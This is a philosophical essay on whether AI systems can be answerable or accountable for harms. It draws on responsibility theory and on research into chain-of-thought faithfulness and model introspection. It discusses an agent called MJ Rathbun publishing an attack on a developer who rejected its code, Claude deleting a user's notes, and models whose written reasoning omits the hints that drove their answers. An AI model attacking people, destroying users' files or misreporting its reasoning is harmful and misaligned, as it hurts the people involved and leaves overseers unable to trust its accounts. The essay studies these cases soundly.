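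Tigard takes seriously the objection that answerable devices could deceive people and remove them further from decisions. He replies that machine answers can remain recognisably different from human ones, and that regulators may need to add safeguards. The first reply helps users avoid mistaking a machine for a person, but an app with an obviously robotic voice could still leave the sponsor out of its answer. Letting someone outside the company check the answers against records of how the app chose the song would help more.

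### Kiener on answers without fault

Kiener turns to the people around the machine. Under what he calls strict moral answerability, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. "Strict" means that they need not be at fault. Williams's blameless lorry driver is answerable because he killed the child and every driver has an obligation to prevent accidents. The child's parents can demand that he tell them what happened and assure them that he took care. He may need to say only that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control.

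Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, since the accident doesn't reflect his judgement. Kiener's argument against this starts from John Gardner's claim that when we fail to act on a reason, it remains as a reason to do the next best thing. Parents who can't take their children to the beach today have a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver was trying to keep pedestrians safe. Now that he has failed, the next best thing includes answering to the family. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect them, which is a further harm.

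Kiener offers this as the best explanation of the case and doesn't claim to have proved it. He is surely right that the driver owes the family something. But he adds that they can demand to hear from the driver even if they already know exactly what happened and that the driver took care. In that case they want acknowledgement and reassurance from him, since he has no judgement to defend. So Kiener and Shoemaker may be describing different obligations under the same name.

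Kiener thinks a great many people will be answerable in cases involving AI. In one of his examples, Carol has designed software that makes a car speed up when its sensors detect a clear road, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for safe conditions. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly on wet roads. The car crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, as are any testers, regulators, designers and executives who contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against it.

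Kiener thinks too many people are responsible for what AI systems do, whereas many philosophers worry that nobody is. It is impractical to demand answers from all of them, but arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few. He suggests that people could volunteer to answer, which would give others permission to hold them answerable without treating them unfairly.

This gives victims people to question, but those people can answer only for their own decisions. Carol can say why she made the car speed up on clear roads. MJ Rathbun's operator can say why they gave an agent a blog and then supervised it so lightly, and Shambaugh is entitled to ask. But the operator claimed not to know why the agent attacked him. If the agent made a judgement, only the agent could answer for it. Otherwise, the attack had a cause that someone might find, but nobody has failed to give a reason for it.

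Kiener argues that by answering, we reaffirm our status as moral and rational agents to whom reasons apply. That argument can't establish that a machine has this status, so it doesn't show that a self-driving car is itself strictly answerable for a crash, even though the car causes the crash and we expect it to avoid hitting people.

### Whether written reasoning matches what drove the answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they give an answer. This text may still leave out what determined the answer, though it looks better than a justification written afterwards. Researchers check for such omissions by adding something to the prompt that they know will influence the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer always came first. The models followed the pattern and chose the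 first option, but their written reasoning didn't mention the pattern.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues gave reasoning models hints about the answer. If a model changes its answer to match a hint, the hint caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models mentioned relying on the hint less than 20 percent of the time.

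The hints are a fairer test of answerability than the pattern. A teacher who marks harshly when tired may not know it, and we wouldn't say he had concealed a reason, because he never treated his tiredness as one. But a statement in the prompt that an expert favours option C is evidence for C. A person who chose C on the expert's word and then presented his own derivation would be giving a false account of his reasons.

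A model's written reasoning is more trustworthy for some tasks than for others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that it tends to be faithful if the model needs it to get the right answer, and evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tests this more directly by inserting errors into the reasoning and checking whether what follows also goes wrong. It concludes that the causal role of the reasoning depends on how difficult the task is. This makes sense, since a model that can't do a long calculation in one step has to use the steps it writes down. If it could have answered immediately, the steps may not have affected the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes an earlier comparison in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models, though that comparison used only hints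 that invited the model to agree with the user.

*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with what they say about themselves, describes a test closer to ordinary questioning. The experimenter changes the factors that the model's reasoning presented as decisive and checks whether its behaviour changes as that reasoning implies. If a model says it rejected a loan application because the applicant's income was too low, the experimenter can raise the income and ask again. The landlord's disappointed applicant might ask a similar question: "Would you have chosen me if I'd had a permanent job?" The landlord can only guess, whereas an experimenter can run the model again. If the model passes, the reason it gave did affect its decision, though it may have left out others that mattered.

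### Whether models can report their internal states

A model can reread its chain of thought, so it can summarize it accurately without access to anything hidden. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models can also report on their internal activity. The experimenter records the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as bread, adds it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asks whether the model detects an injected thought and what it is about. Because the experimenter chose the concept, the right answer is known. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time.

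Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen and Llama, with 821 concepts. Neither model reported an injection when there had been none. Qwen detected 53.9 percent of injections and Llama 31.7 percent when the concept was injected at the best point in the network, but neither named the right concept more than 14 percent of the time at any injection point. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" in 74.8 percent of cases. Wrong guesses also tended to appear earlier in the reply than right ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but can't identify it, so they make up a concept.

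Even when a model detects an injected concept, it may only be responding to something odd. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they left the model's internal activity alone but used a prompt saying that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often classified these trials as injections. When "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a third possible answer, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the original task doesn't demonstrate introspection, but they don't conclude that models lack it.

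More recently, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected an internal pattern representing pain into a model. The result doesn't depend on whether the model felt any pain. The pattern changed the model's behaviour, and the experimenters could detect it at the place where the model forms its answer. They could also train the model to name it without error. Without that training, none of the ways of asking that were tested produced more reports of pain than matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. So a state can influence a model and be available for it to report, yet still go unreported.

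An injected pattern isn't a reason the model acted on, so these results bear only indirectly on answerability. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing it. They trained models to make choices by giving particular weights to different attributes, as a buyer might care twice as much about a flat's size as its location. The weights were random, so the models couldn't work them out from what people usually prefer. They then asked the models how much each attribute counted. The correlation between reported and actual weights, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.54 for one model and 0.50 for another. After training in self-report, it rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

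Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been drawing on stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing their decisions as they made them. This hardly matters for answerability, because a landlord who knows that he always puts income first can give his reasons truthfully without having observed himself making the decision.

Training can also produce accurate reports for the wrong reason. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary training on correct self-reports could teach a model to give them without drawing on the state they describe. Altering the state during training, so that the correct report changed with it, fixed this. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that when models were trained to explain their own behaviour, their explanations tracked later changes in that behaviour, even though the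 explanations they trained on stayed the same. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that faithful self-report appeared quite suddenly, long after a model had learned to make the decisions it was reporting.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that models can have privileged access to their own states for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but that this access is neither universal nor reliable. That seems a fair summary. Because training can change how models report on themselves, the unreliability of today's self-reports is a poor reason for a permanent exemption.

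### How well people do

People also get their own reasons wrong. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are largely unaware of what drives most of their choices and mostly guess at the reasons afterwards. Experiments on "choice blindness" seem to support this. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure, in which people choose between two options and the experimenter secretly swaps the chosen one for the other. Many fail to notice and go on to explain why they picked the option they had rejected.

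The effect has limits. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), 88 people rated how sympathetic 20 faces looked on a ten-point scale, and later were asked to justify some of their ratings. The researchers had changed three of those ratings by three points. Participants missed the change in nearly 41 percent of these trials. But when they were told about the trick and asked for their original ratings, they gave the false one only 3 percent of the time. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* similarly argues that many participants detect a swap, and that some of them may not mention it.

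*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparison with Plunkett's models. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights that best fitted their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Some people had considered only one attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

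On these figures, untrained models did about as well as people choosing films, and trained models came close to people choosing homes. The tasks differed, since the people had their own preferences and the models had weights that experimenters had given them. But the results do count against the idea that people meet a standard that machines fail.

Morris and colleagues also showed each participant's choices to other people and paid them for accurately inferring the participant's weights. The participants described their own decisions more accurately than these observers did, so they probably weren't just drawing conclusions from their own behaviour. The evidence for a similar advantage in models is mixed. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues in which a model learned to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations,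 apparently using information that the behaviour alone didn't provide. In another experiment, models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

### A partly answerable machine

We don't exempt people from responsibility for their choices just because they explain them unreliably, as many people often do. A man who misreports why he chose a film is still answerable for the choice, because he can recognize reasons against it and choose differently next time. Shoemaker's condition concerns this ability to respond to reasons, which someone can have without being able to report their own reasons accurately.

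So it matters more whether a model can defend and revise its judgements. Models can often do both within a conversation. When a user points out a flaw in its argument, a good model will repair the argument or withdraw it. But a model may also withdraw a view because the user sounds annoyed, rather than because the objection is sound. To tell the difference, one would have to raise both good and bad objections and see whether the model gives way only to the good ones.

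Revision also has to last, so the landlord who admits his mistake should treat the next applicant differently. A chatbot that keeps nothing between conversations can correct a particular answer but doesn't learn from the mistake. An agent that keeps notes is better placed to learn. MJ Rathbun could edit the file that shaped its later behaviour, so it could in principle have recorded that it shouldn't publish attacks on people who reject its code.

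A system that reasons well but reports its reasons unreliably is therefore best described as partly answerable, provided that responding to reasons doesn't require consciousness or the kind of intrinsic meaning that Keshet thinks language models lack. If it does, Tollon's full exemption may be right, leaving only Tigard's technological answerability. Otherwise, the exemption varies from one decision to another, as it may for the psychopath who can answer for choosing a shop with cameras but not for ignoring the cashier's terror. A model is most plausibly answerable for a decision that it had to work through in writing, if changing the considerations it cited would change the result and it can act on a correction later. It isn't answerable for an answer that it reached at once and then justified with unrelated reasoning, even if that reasoning is persuasive.

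Shambaugh can show that the arguments in MJ Rathbun's post are bad whether or not they led the agent to attack him. To disapprove of the agent's judgement as well, he would need evidence that they did. Asking the agent wouldn't settle this, because he has no way to check its answer.

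## Holding a machine to account without resentment

Even if MJ Rathbun had a spiteful character and could state some of its reasons, Shambaugh might feel foolish resenting it. Someone who resents you wants something back from you, and it is hard to see how a program could give it. Gary Watson made a similar argument in "Responsibility and the Limits of Evil" (1987), which discusses Robert Harris.

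### Blame as moral address

Telech (2021), in *Praise as Moral Address*, credits Watson with the idea that reactive attitudes are "incipient forms of communication" or "forms of moral address". They are only incipient because people often keep resentment to themselves. A woman may never tell her brother that he should have asked before taking their mother's ring, but her resentment already amounts to that complaint, addressed to him. On this view, to resent someone is to address a demand to them, even if silently. A demand makes sense only if its addressee can understand it, so resentment makes sense only toward someone who can understand the demand.

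Watson fills a gap in Strawson's theory. In *Free Will XI*, his lecture notes on Watson's paper, Holton points out that Strawson can easily explain excuses, because they show that there was no ill will to resent. It is less obvious why we shouldn't resent a small child who does want to hurt her brother. Watson answers that it makes no sense to address a moral demand to someone who can't yet grasp it.

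Telech notes that philosophers who follow Watson usually take the address to be a demand. That description fits resentment better than gratitude, since you demand nothing from a neighbour when you thank him for clearing your path. But thanking someone also requires that they can understand the thanks, so the argument probably extends to gratitude.

Watson saw a difficulty here. A thoroughly evil man may be so far outside the moral community that its demands mean nothing to him, in which case his evil would exempt him. Robert Wallace calls this disturbing, and McKenna's *The limits of evil and the role of moral address* (1998) describes it as treating extreme evil as its own excuse. The natural solution, as with Talbert's Mafiosi, is to distinguish people who can't understand a moral demand from people who won't listen to one.

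Current language models can often say what an angry person objects to, why it was wrong and what would put it right, and many people do this badly. If understanding a demand means being able to do this, Watson's argument gives us no reason to exempt the models. Anyone who wants to exempt them has to say that an angry person is demanding something more.

Suppose a colleague reads your private letters aloud in the office. You confront him, and he says, "Noted, it won't happen again." He means it and keeps his word, but is otherwise unmoved. He has understood the instruction, but most people would feel that he had missed the point, because they would also want him to mind what he had done.

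### Whether the target must be capable of guilt

Smith and Vickers (2021), in *Statistically responsible artificial intelligences*, hold that a responsible agent must be able to have reactive attitudes, to recognise those of others as demands for a certain kind of treatment, and to respond to them. They follow Pamela Hieronymi in looking to the capacities that members of the actual moral community ordinarily have, which explains the "statistically" in their title.

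Smith and Vickers distinguish "weak AI", which imitates human behaviour without any inner life, from "strong AI", which behaves just as people do and has an inner life. They think resenting a weak AI is like resenting a coffee table after banging your knee on it, however well the AI responds to your fury. They argue that a strong AI with the right emotions could be responsible, since being made of code doesn't matter morally. Intelligence alone isn't enough, and they illustrate this with Winston, an AI assistant in Dan Brown's novel *Origin*, which arranges its owner's public assassination as the most efficient way to publicise his announcement. Winston lacks empathy, so they don't count it as a strong AI of the relevant kind.

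Weak AI has no inner life by definition, so its exemption follows almost immediately. Deciding whether a given system is weak or strong is much harder. Smith and Vickers reply that we hold our neighbours responsible even though we can't look inside them either. But they doubt that the observational standards we use for people will work for machines, and they recommend a healthy scepticism about any particular system.

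Their appeal to what is ordinary conflicts with one of their own examples. They consider whether weak AIs might one day make so many moral decisions that the AIs' capacities became the ordinary ones. They answer that numbers wouldn't matter, since we wouldn't blame a three-year-old for murder even if 55 percent of the world's population were three or younger. That is surely right, but the capacities of three-year-olds would then be the ordinary ones. So the child must be exempt because she can't do something that blame requires of her, whatever most people are like. Watson's argument explains this better than an appeal to what is ordinary.

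An accountable agent probably does not need the whole set of reactive attitudes either. A woman so meek that she has never resented anyone can still betray a friend and feel awful about it, and the friend's anger would be fitting. If the friend wants her to mind what she did, she needs to be capable of guilt or remorse, but she does not need to be capable of resenting other people.

Companies seem to be a counterexample even to this weaker requirement. People resent tobacco companies for lying about cigarettes, and a company has no feelings apart from those of its members. Smith and Vickers draw on Deborah Tollefsen, who argues that a company can deliberate and respond to moral criticism as a group, and on Margaret Gilbert, who thinks groups can have reactive attitudes of their own. A person can feel remorse as a member of a group for something they would never have done themselves. Even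 if these accounts of groups are right, a machine has no members to feel remorse on its behalf.

A machine might have guilt without feeling anything. Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, rejects the common argument that machines can't have emotions because they can't have feelings, though he doesn't claim to have shown decisively that machines can have emotions. Psychologists usually treat a feeling as only one component of an emotion. Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, gives the example of a hiker who sees a bear. She judges it dangerous, her heart races, her jaw drops, she wants to run, she stops noticing the trees, and she has an unpleasant feeling. By analogy, a machine could judge that it had wronged someone, keep returning to the matter and try to repair the damage without feeling bad.

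*Robots and reactive attitudes* (Antill, 2024) argues that a sophisticated AI could be a fitting object of reactive attitudes such as love even if it weren't conscious. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* reaches a similar conclusion about blame. Using the example of a military robot that commits a war crime, it argues that future robots able to respond to criticism could be blameworthy even though they couldn't feel pain. Love is the easier case, because people love many things that can't respond to them. Blame is harder because it raises the question of whether a victim should be satisfied with a wrongdoer who does everything a guilty person does but feels nothing.

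The example of the colleague with the letters can't settle whether guilt requires a feeling. If he lay awake over what he had done and went out of his way to make it up to you, you would assume he felt bad, so it is hard to imagine the behaviour without the feeling. Nerantzi thinks the feeling is essential, because one must know what pain is like to understand what it is to harm someone. In any case, a chatbot that retains nothing between conversations lacks even the behavioural side of guilt, since any contrition it expresses ends with the conversation.

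### How far AI systems resemble psychopaths

News articles sometimes call AI systems psychopaths, and Nerantzi takes the comparison seriously to see what it implies for moral and criminal responsibility. She begins with Jack Henry Abbott, a diagnosed psychopath who wrote that there were emotions he knew "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". A language model also learns about emotion from words. Nerantzi compares AI agents that choose whatever action will best achieve a given goal with "subclinical" psychopaths, who lack empathy and remorse but are neither impulsive nor erratic, and often do well in business.

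Psychopaths and AI systems both lack moral emotions but can reason about how to achieve their goals. Both can also recognise what someone else is feeling and produce a suitable response. If you are angry with either, you may get an apology and even improved behaviour, but not remorse. On Shoemaker's account, the psychopath's lack of empathy is enough to make resentment unfitting, and the same would be true of an AI system that lacked it.

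But they lack these emotions for different reasons. A psychopath is conscious and feels pleasure and pain, but has missing or badly impaired moral emotions. Nerantzi holds that there isn't enough evidence that AI systems feel anything. She cites a 2016 experiment by Sarah Brislin and colleagues in which psychopathic people tolerated more pain, which may help explain their indifference to other people's pain. This makes them only slightly more like AI systems, because someone with a high tolerance for pain still feels it.

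The comparison with psychopaths also fits poorly because it suggests that AI systems are selfish. Nerantzi likens both the psychopath and the AI agent to *homo economicus*, the perfectly self-interested person of economic theory. But a psychopath wants money or status for himself, whereas the agents she describes pursue goals that other people gave them and can't reconsider those goals. Present language models fit even less well, since Zhou and Ackerman found that models did no better work when winning would fund an outcome they had ranked highly.

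Some of the evidence about psychopaths would mean little if it came from a machine. When James Blair and colleagues asked psychopaths why it is wrong to hit a child, some replied, "It's not socially acceptable", as though hitting only broke a convention, like talking in class. That answer is revealing because they had had a lifetime to learn a better one. A language model would probably give a much better answer, but it might reflect only the many human discussions in its training text of why hurting people is wrong. It wouldn't show that the model had the moral emotions psychopaths lack.

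One reason for not blaming psychopaths is that it would be unfair to make them bear resentment and punishment for something they couldn't understand. If a machine can't suffer, blaming it isn't unfair to it in this way, so someone who exempts both psychopaths and machines may need a different argument for each.

Comparing machines to psychopaths also gives little support for resenting machines, even if Talbert is right that psychopaths are fitting targets of resentment because they treat your pain as no reason to stop. That argument presupposes someone with a point of view from which your pain doesn't count, and a person could accept it while denying that any existing machine has such a point of view.

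The law currently holds psychopaths criminally responsible because they know what they are doing and can choose whether to do it. Most writers on AI deny that machines can be criminally responsible, often because machines lack moral emotions. Nerantzi argues that these positions are in tension, since a lack of moral emotions should either count in favour of psychopaths too or not be enough by itself to exempt machines. She is right, but as she acknowledges, her argument has little force against anyone who exempts machines because machines aren't conscious or can't choose their own goals.

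### Responsibility without blame in the clinic

Shoemaker defines being accountable as being a fitting target of feelings such as resentment. "Accountability without resentment" can therefore mean either that resentment is fitting but people have good reason to withhold it, or that resentment is unfitting but some other part of the practice of holding people to account remains.

Hanna Pickard, a philosopher who has also worked in a clinic for people with personality disorder, provides the best-known human model. In *Responsibility without Blame* (2012), Pickard describes a trap people fall into when someone with a mental disorder hurts others. They assume they should either help him without blaming him, because he couldn't control what he did, or blame him without helping him, because he could. Clinicians have to avoid both responses, because a patient who believes he has no control over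 his behaviour has little reason to try to change it, and a patient who faces constant blame may give up or leave treatment.

Pickard's solution is to distinguish detached blame from affective blame. Detached blame is a judgement that someone is at fault. Miranda Fricker gives a similar example in *What's the Point of Blame?* (2016): "I blame the carpenter for the warped table top." Blame of this kind is little more than a dispassionate judgement about whose fault something is. Affective blame adds anger, resentment or contempt. According to *Shared Decision Making in Psychiatry*, it also involves feeling entitled to those emotions. Someone may be furious with a patient, know that the fury is a problem, and not feel entitled to it.

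Clinicians who take this stance still hold patients to account. In *From the Consulting Room to the Court Room?*, Pickard and the legal scholar Nicola Lacey argue that one can impose consequences in proportion to what someone did while showing concern, respect and compassion. They propose extending this to criminal punishment. Their later article *To Blame or to Forgive?* distinguishes whether a patient has enough choice and control to be responsible from how other people respond.

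Holding someone to account without resentment isn't easy. In the *Prison Service Journal*, Pickard admits to having had no idea at first how anyone could do it with a patient who was angry and threatening and knew exactly what he was doing. *The place of free will and agency in psychiatric practice* reports that paying attention to a patient's history helps staff, as it tends to arouse compassion. Brandenburg and Strijbos point out that the stance comes from work with borderline personality disorder and addiction, and ask whether it extends to people with other diagnoses.

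An AI user could copy parts of Pickard's approach. Baude could tell Claude, without anger, that it had deleted his notes, ask it to help recover them, and stop letting it delete files. But Pickard's patients can understand what the clinician tells them, accept that they did wrong and try to do better. The clinician still addresses the patient, only without anger, so the approach still needs a hearer who can understand, as Watson requires. Its success with patients is no evidence that it would make sense with a machine that couldn't understand.

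The reasons for withholding resentment also differ. Lacey and Pickard say that someone who does wrong with the necessary capacities and no excuse is blameworthy. A clinician may avoid resenting such a patient because resentment would wreck the treatment, even if it would be fitting. The usual reason for not resenting Claude is that resentment would be unfitting. Pickard's cases therefore establish that people can hold someone to account without *feeling* resentment, but not that someone can be accountable when resenting them would be unfitting.

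Some of Pickard's patients do have excuses, and she thinks that a person with an excuse can be responsible without being blameworthy. Those patients would be closer to the machine. *No Blame No Gain?*, an article about errors in medicine, objects that judging someone responsible, without criticising their character or motives, is not enough to count as blame. If so, detached blame of a machine might only be the observation that the machine, rather than the user, deleted the files.

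Watson's grander examples of confrontation without resentment were Gandhi and Martin Luther King. Menges mentions in *How Not to Defend Moral Blame* that Watson described them as confronting their oppressors without blaming them in an objectionable way. Both men demanded a great deal from the oppressors and assumed the oppressors were capable of shame.

### What blaming a machine could achieve

The other way to have accountability without fitting resentment is to ask which benefits of blame people could still get by blaming a machine. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) examine six functions of blame, which they take to include anything from open anger to calmly unfriending someone online. They conclude that we have a *pro tanto* reason to blame AI systems, meaning a genuine reason that others might outweigh.

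They give up on retribution, the idea that blame helps give the guilty what they deserve. They doubt that making guilty people suffer is good in any way. Blaming a machine is also unlikely to hurt it, since it probably has no painful experiences and there is little reason to think that blame would frustrate its desires.

Blame can also change behaviour. Altehenger and Menges suggest that a human supervisor could review complaints about a system and reprogram it, or that the system could learn from the complaints directly. They expect this might work better than blaming people, because a machine doesn't suffer from weakness of will and a well-programmed one won't blame you back. The attack on Shambaugh suggests that whether a machine blames you back depends a lot on the programming. It is also unclear that the blame would contribute anything, since a developer can learn as much from a click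 on a thumbs-down button as from a reproachful message.

Blame can start a conversation in which the wrongdoer explains himself and perhaps asks for forgiveness. Altehenger and Menges thought that the AI systems of the time couldn't take part in such a conversation because they couldn't explain or justify their decisions. Today's models can do some of this, though unreliably. But the case for blaming machines doesn't depend on how well they converse. People still discuss the crimes of long-dead slaveholders and Nazis, partly to improve their own moral understanding. Pedestrians could likewise discuss a self-driving car that puts its passengers' speed above pedestrians' safety.

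Protest and signalling don't need a responsive machine either. A pedestrian who protests against the car's priorities stands up for her own safety whether or not the car understands her. Altehenger and Menges also imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers first. A diner who objects signals to the other customers that he is on their side.

These last three functions still work well with a machine because their audience is other people, so they are a weak basis for holding the *machine* to account. The diner could send the same signal by complaining loudly to the manager, who could also do something about the robot. Altehenger and Menges reply that the real culprit may not be around when a victim needs support. They are right, but the diner can say "This is racist, and I'm not putting up with it" without resenting the robot. The comparison with the dead is also imperfect, because a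 dead slaveholder could once have understood the complaint.

Altehenger and Menges then argue that it might be all right to blame a machine even if it isn't blameworthy. Blaming an innocent person is usually wrong because it hurts them unfairly, and this objection doesn't apply if blame can't hurt the machine. But blame can be mistaken without being unfair. Someone who resents a coffee table isn't unfair to it, but they have made a mistake about coffee tables. As Levy points out in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, good consequences might justify someone in expressing an attitude or imposing a sanction even when they wouldn't be justified in having the attitude. So Altehenger and Menges have a decent case for sometimes *acting* toward a machine as we do when we blame someone, but they have given no reason to think that resenting it would be fitting.

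They accept that blaming a machine could distract attention from its makers. They reply that this risk may outweigh the reason for blaming the machine in some cases, but that in others there may be no blameworthy human to distract from.

### Scanlon and changed relations

The remaining function is relationship management, which Altehenger and Menges take from T. M. Scanlon. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon proposed that to blame someone is to judge that they have impaired their relationship with you and to change your attitudes accordingly. If a friend mocks you behind your back, for example, you may stop confiding in him. You need not feel angry, so Scanlon's account looks like a promising model for accountability without resentment.

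Scanlon's account covers more than friendship. After a ferry accident with many deaths, people may withdraw the trust they normally place in a ferry company, for instance by revoking its licence. He also thinks people have relationships with their pets. According to Altehenger and Menges, Scanlon holds that anything can be a party to a relationship if it can make decisions and can regularly and non-accidentally conform to the relationship's standards. They argue that many AI systems meet these conditions.

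Their main example adapts Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, in which the butler Stevens takes great pride in drawing up the staff plan. If Stevens became careless about it, his employer might give the job to someone else. Now suppose an AI system does the job, and its users have trained it to put the staff plan before tasks such as searching for bargains. After working well for a long time, it starts to put the bargains first, and the household suffers quarrels and unnecessary dismissals. The users stop relying on the system and order a new one.

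But people also stop relying on a boiler that keeps breaking down, and replace it. The users' response has to involve something more to count as blame. Altehenger and Menges can say that the AI system, unlike the boiler, had priorities, and that the users are responding to those priorities. That difference is real, but attributability blame already captures it. The users judge that the system has bad priorities and lower their expectations of it.

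There is also less to lose with a machine. When you stop confiding in your friend, you also no longer think he wishes you well. Most people never believed that about their scheduling software. But someone who thinks of a companion chatbot as a friend may well feel let down by it and become more distant toward it. Scanlon's theory describes her response accurately, but whether the response is fitting depends on whether the chatbot ever had any attitude toward her.

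### Sanctions and management

In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) proposes a more practical kind of accountability. He draws on Strawson, Watson and Shoemaker to argue that we can hold machines responsible in some ways, including by sanctioning them. We might restrict a harmful system's use or rewrite its code. Tigard compares this to fining companies, which we do even though a company is unlikely to show the emotional response we would want from a person. He grants that such measures may fail against a machine more intelligent than people.

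The obvious objection is that these sanctions are what Strawson called management. Michael Smith, in *Gary Watson*, describes the view Strawson opposed, which is that holding people responsible is justified because it regulates their conduct. Strawson called those who held this view optimists, and replied that we could regulate someone's conduct this way even if they weren't responsible at all. Rewriting a program improves its behavior, as shortening a dog's lead improves the dog's, but if nobody is addressing a demand to the machine, it seems misleading to call the change in its code a form of accountability.

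In his notes, Tigard mentions a related objection from R. Jay Wallace, that accounts based on consequences may fail to separate wrongdoers from everyone else. Suppose that banning every coding agent from GitHub would prevent more attacks than banning MJ Rathbun alone. If sanctions are only a means of prevention, we have the same sort of reason to ban agents that have never attacked anyone. Tigard responds that he is looking for general ways of holding very different things responsible, but he concedes most of the objection by admitting that these fall short of the responsibility we ascribe to people.

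A better reply is that people often impose sanctions without resentment, and nobody calls this management. A football referee who sends off a player for a dangerous tackle needn't resent him. The sanction still differs from fencing off a muddy goalmouth, because the player knew the rule, could have followed it and deserves the penalty. If the referee learned that an opponent had pushed the player into the tackle, the red card would be a mistake, even if it made the rest of the match safer.

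Someone could similarly set a standard that a machine can represent and follow, and sanction the machine only if it breached that standard when it could have complied. They would tell the machine what the sanction is for, and drop the sanction if it gave a good enough answer. This would at least distinguish the guilty from the innocent.

Michael Smith's theory helps test the condition that the machine could have complied. He thinks people are at fault when they had the capacity to avoid a harm and failed to exercise it. Having the capacity means, roughly, that they succeed in many nearby possible situations. We can look for such situations for a program by rerunning it with small changes. If an agent nearly always refrains from attacking people who reject its code, its one attack looks like a failure to use a capacity it has. If it attacks them every time, it probably lacks the capacity.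 This is only an analogy, because Smith has human self-control and attention in mind, and a program's good record might have some other cause.

The reply answers the charge of *mere* management, provided that the machine can respond to reasons. But the practice it defends is closer to answerability with penalties than to accountability. The man injured in the tackle can also fittingly be angry at the player who made it, and may want him to be sorry. The machine case has no equivalent of this. Accountability in Shoemaker's sense concerns how seriously an agent takes other people, and a machine can follow a rule about deleting files without taking anyone seriously.

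These views would lead Baude to treat Claude somewhat differently after losing his notes:

| View | What he says to Claude | What he does next |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and Vickers, if Claude is weak AI | Only what helps to recover the files | Treats the loss as a product failure and complains to Anthropic |
| Pickard's stance, extended to machines | Calmly explains the harm and asks what it will do differently | Limits its access in proportion to the harm, and explains why |
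| Scanlon | Nothing, unless he wants to | Trusts it less and gives it less important work |
| Altehenger and Menges | Perhaps a reproach, mainly for others to hear | Criticises it publicly, and Anthropic too if Anthropic is at fault |
| Tigard | Whatever helps to correct it | Restricts its use or asks the developer to change it |

On any of these views, he would be wise to keep backups and stop Claude from deleting files. The views differ more clearly in practice if Claude replies that his instructions were ambiguous. If he is only managing Claude, he would use the reply to write better instructions. If he is holding it to account, even without resentment, he would also have to consider whether the reply is a good defence, and restore Claude's access if it is.

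## The growing child and responsibility in degrees

When a ten-year-old reads her older brother's messages, her parents may take away her phone, tell her why, and give it back early if she has a good defence. They are holding her to account, but not as they would an adult. She knows the messages are private and can be sorry for hurting him, but she understands his embarrassment less well than an adult would and is worse at resisting curiosity. Her exemption is partial in degree because she has the capacities responsibility requires, but they are less developed. Strawson called such treatment a compromise that keeps shifting as the child grows. Her parents may also treat her as slightly more responsible than she is, hoping this will help her become that responsible. Both practices might seem to suit AI systems, since developers improve them from one version to the next and gradually allow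 them to do more.

### Matching resentment to responsibility

Parents adjust what they feel as well as what they do. They may laugh when a three-year-old lies about a broken vase but get properly angry when a fifteen-year-old tells the same lie. Daniel Coren (2023), in *Resentment, Parenting, and Strawson's Compatibilism*, argues that the conditions for being responsible change gradually as a person's empathy and quality of will develop. In passages that Carty quotes, Coren says that parents regard children as at least partly suitable targets of reactive attitudes, but not as suitable targets of the full range. Both parents' concern about how a child regards other people and the attitudes that express this concern come in fine degrees.

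Coren's account helps to answer an objection to Strawson that Carty describes. If people are responsible because others hold them responsible, it seems we could make babies responsible by starting to resent them, which is absurd. Coren holds that children become fitting targets of resentment only gradually. This answers the objection, provided that resentment is fitting because of something about the child, not because many people feel it. By the same reasoning, chatbots wouldn't become responsible if most of their users began to resent them.

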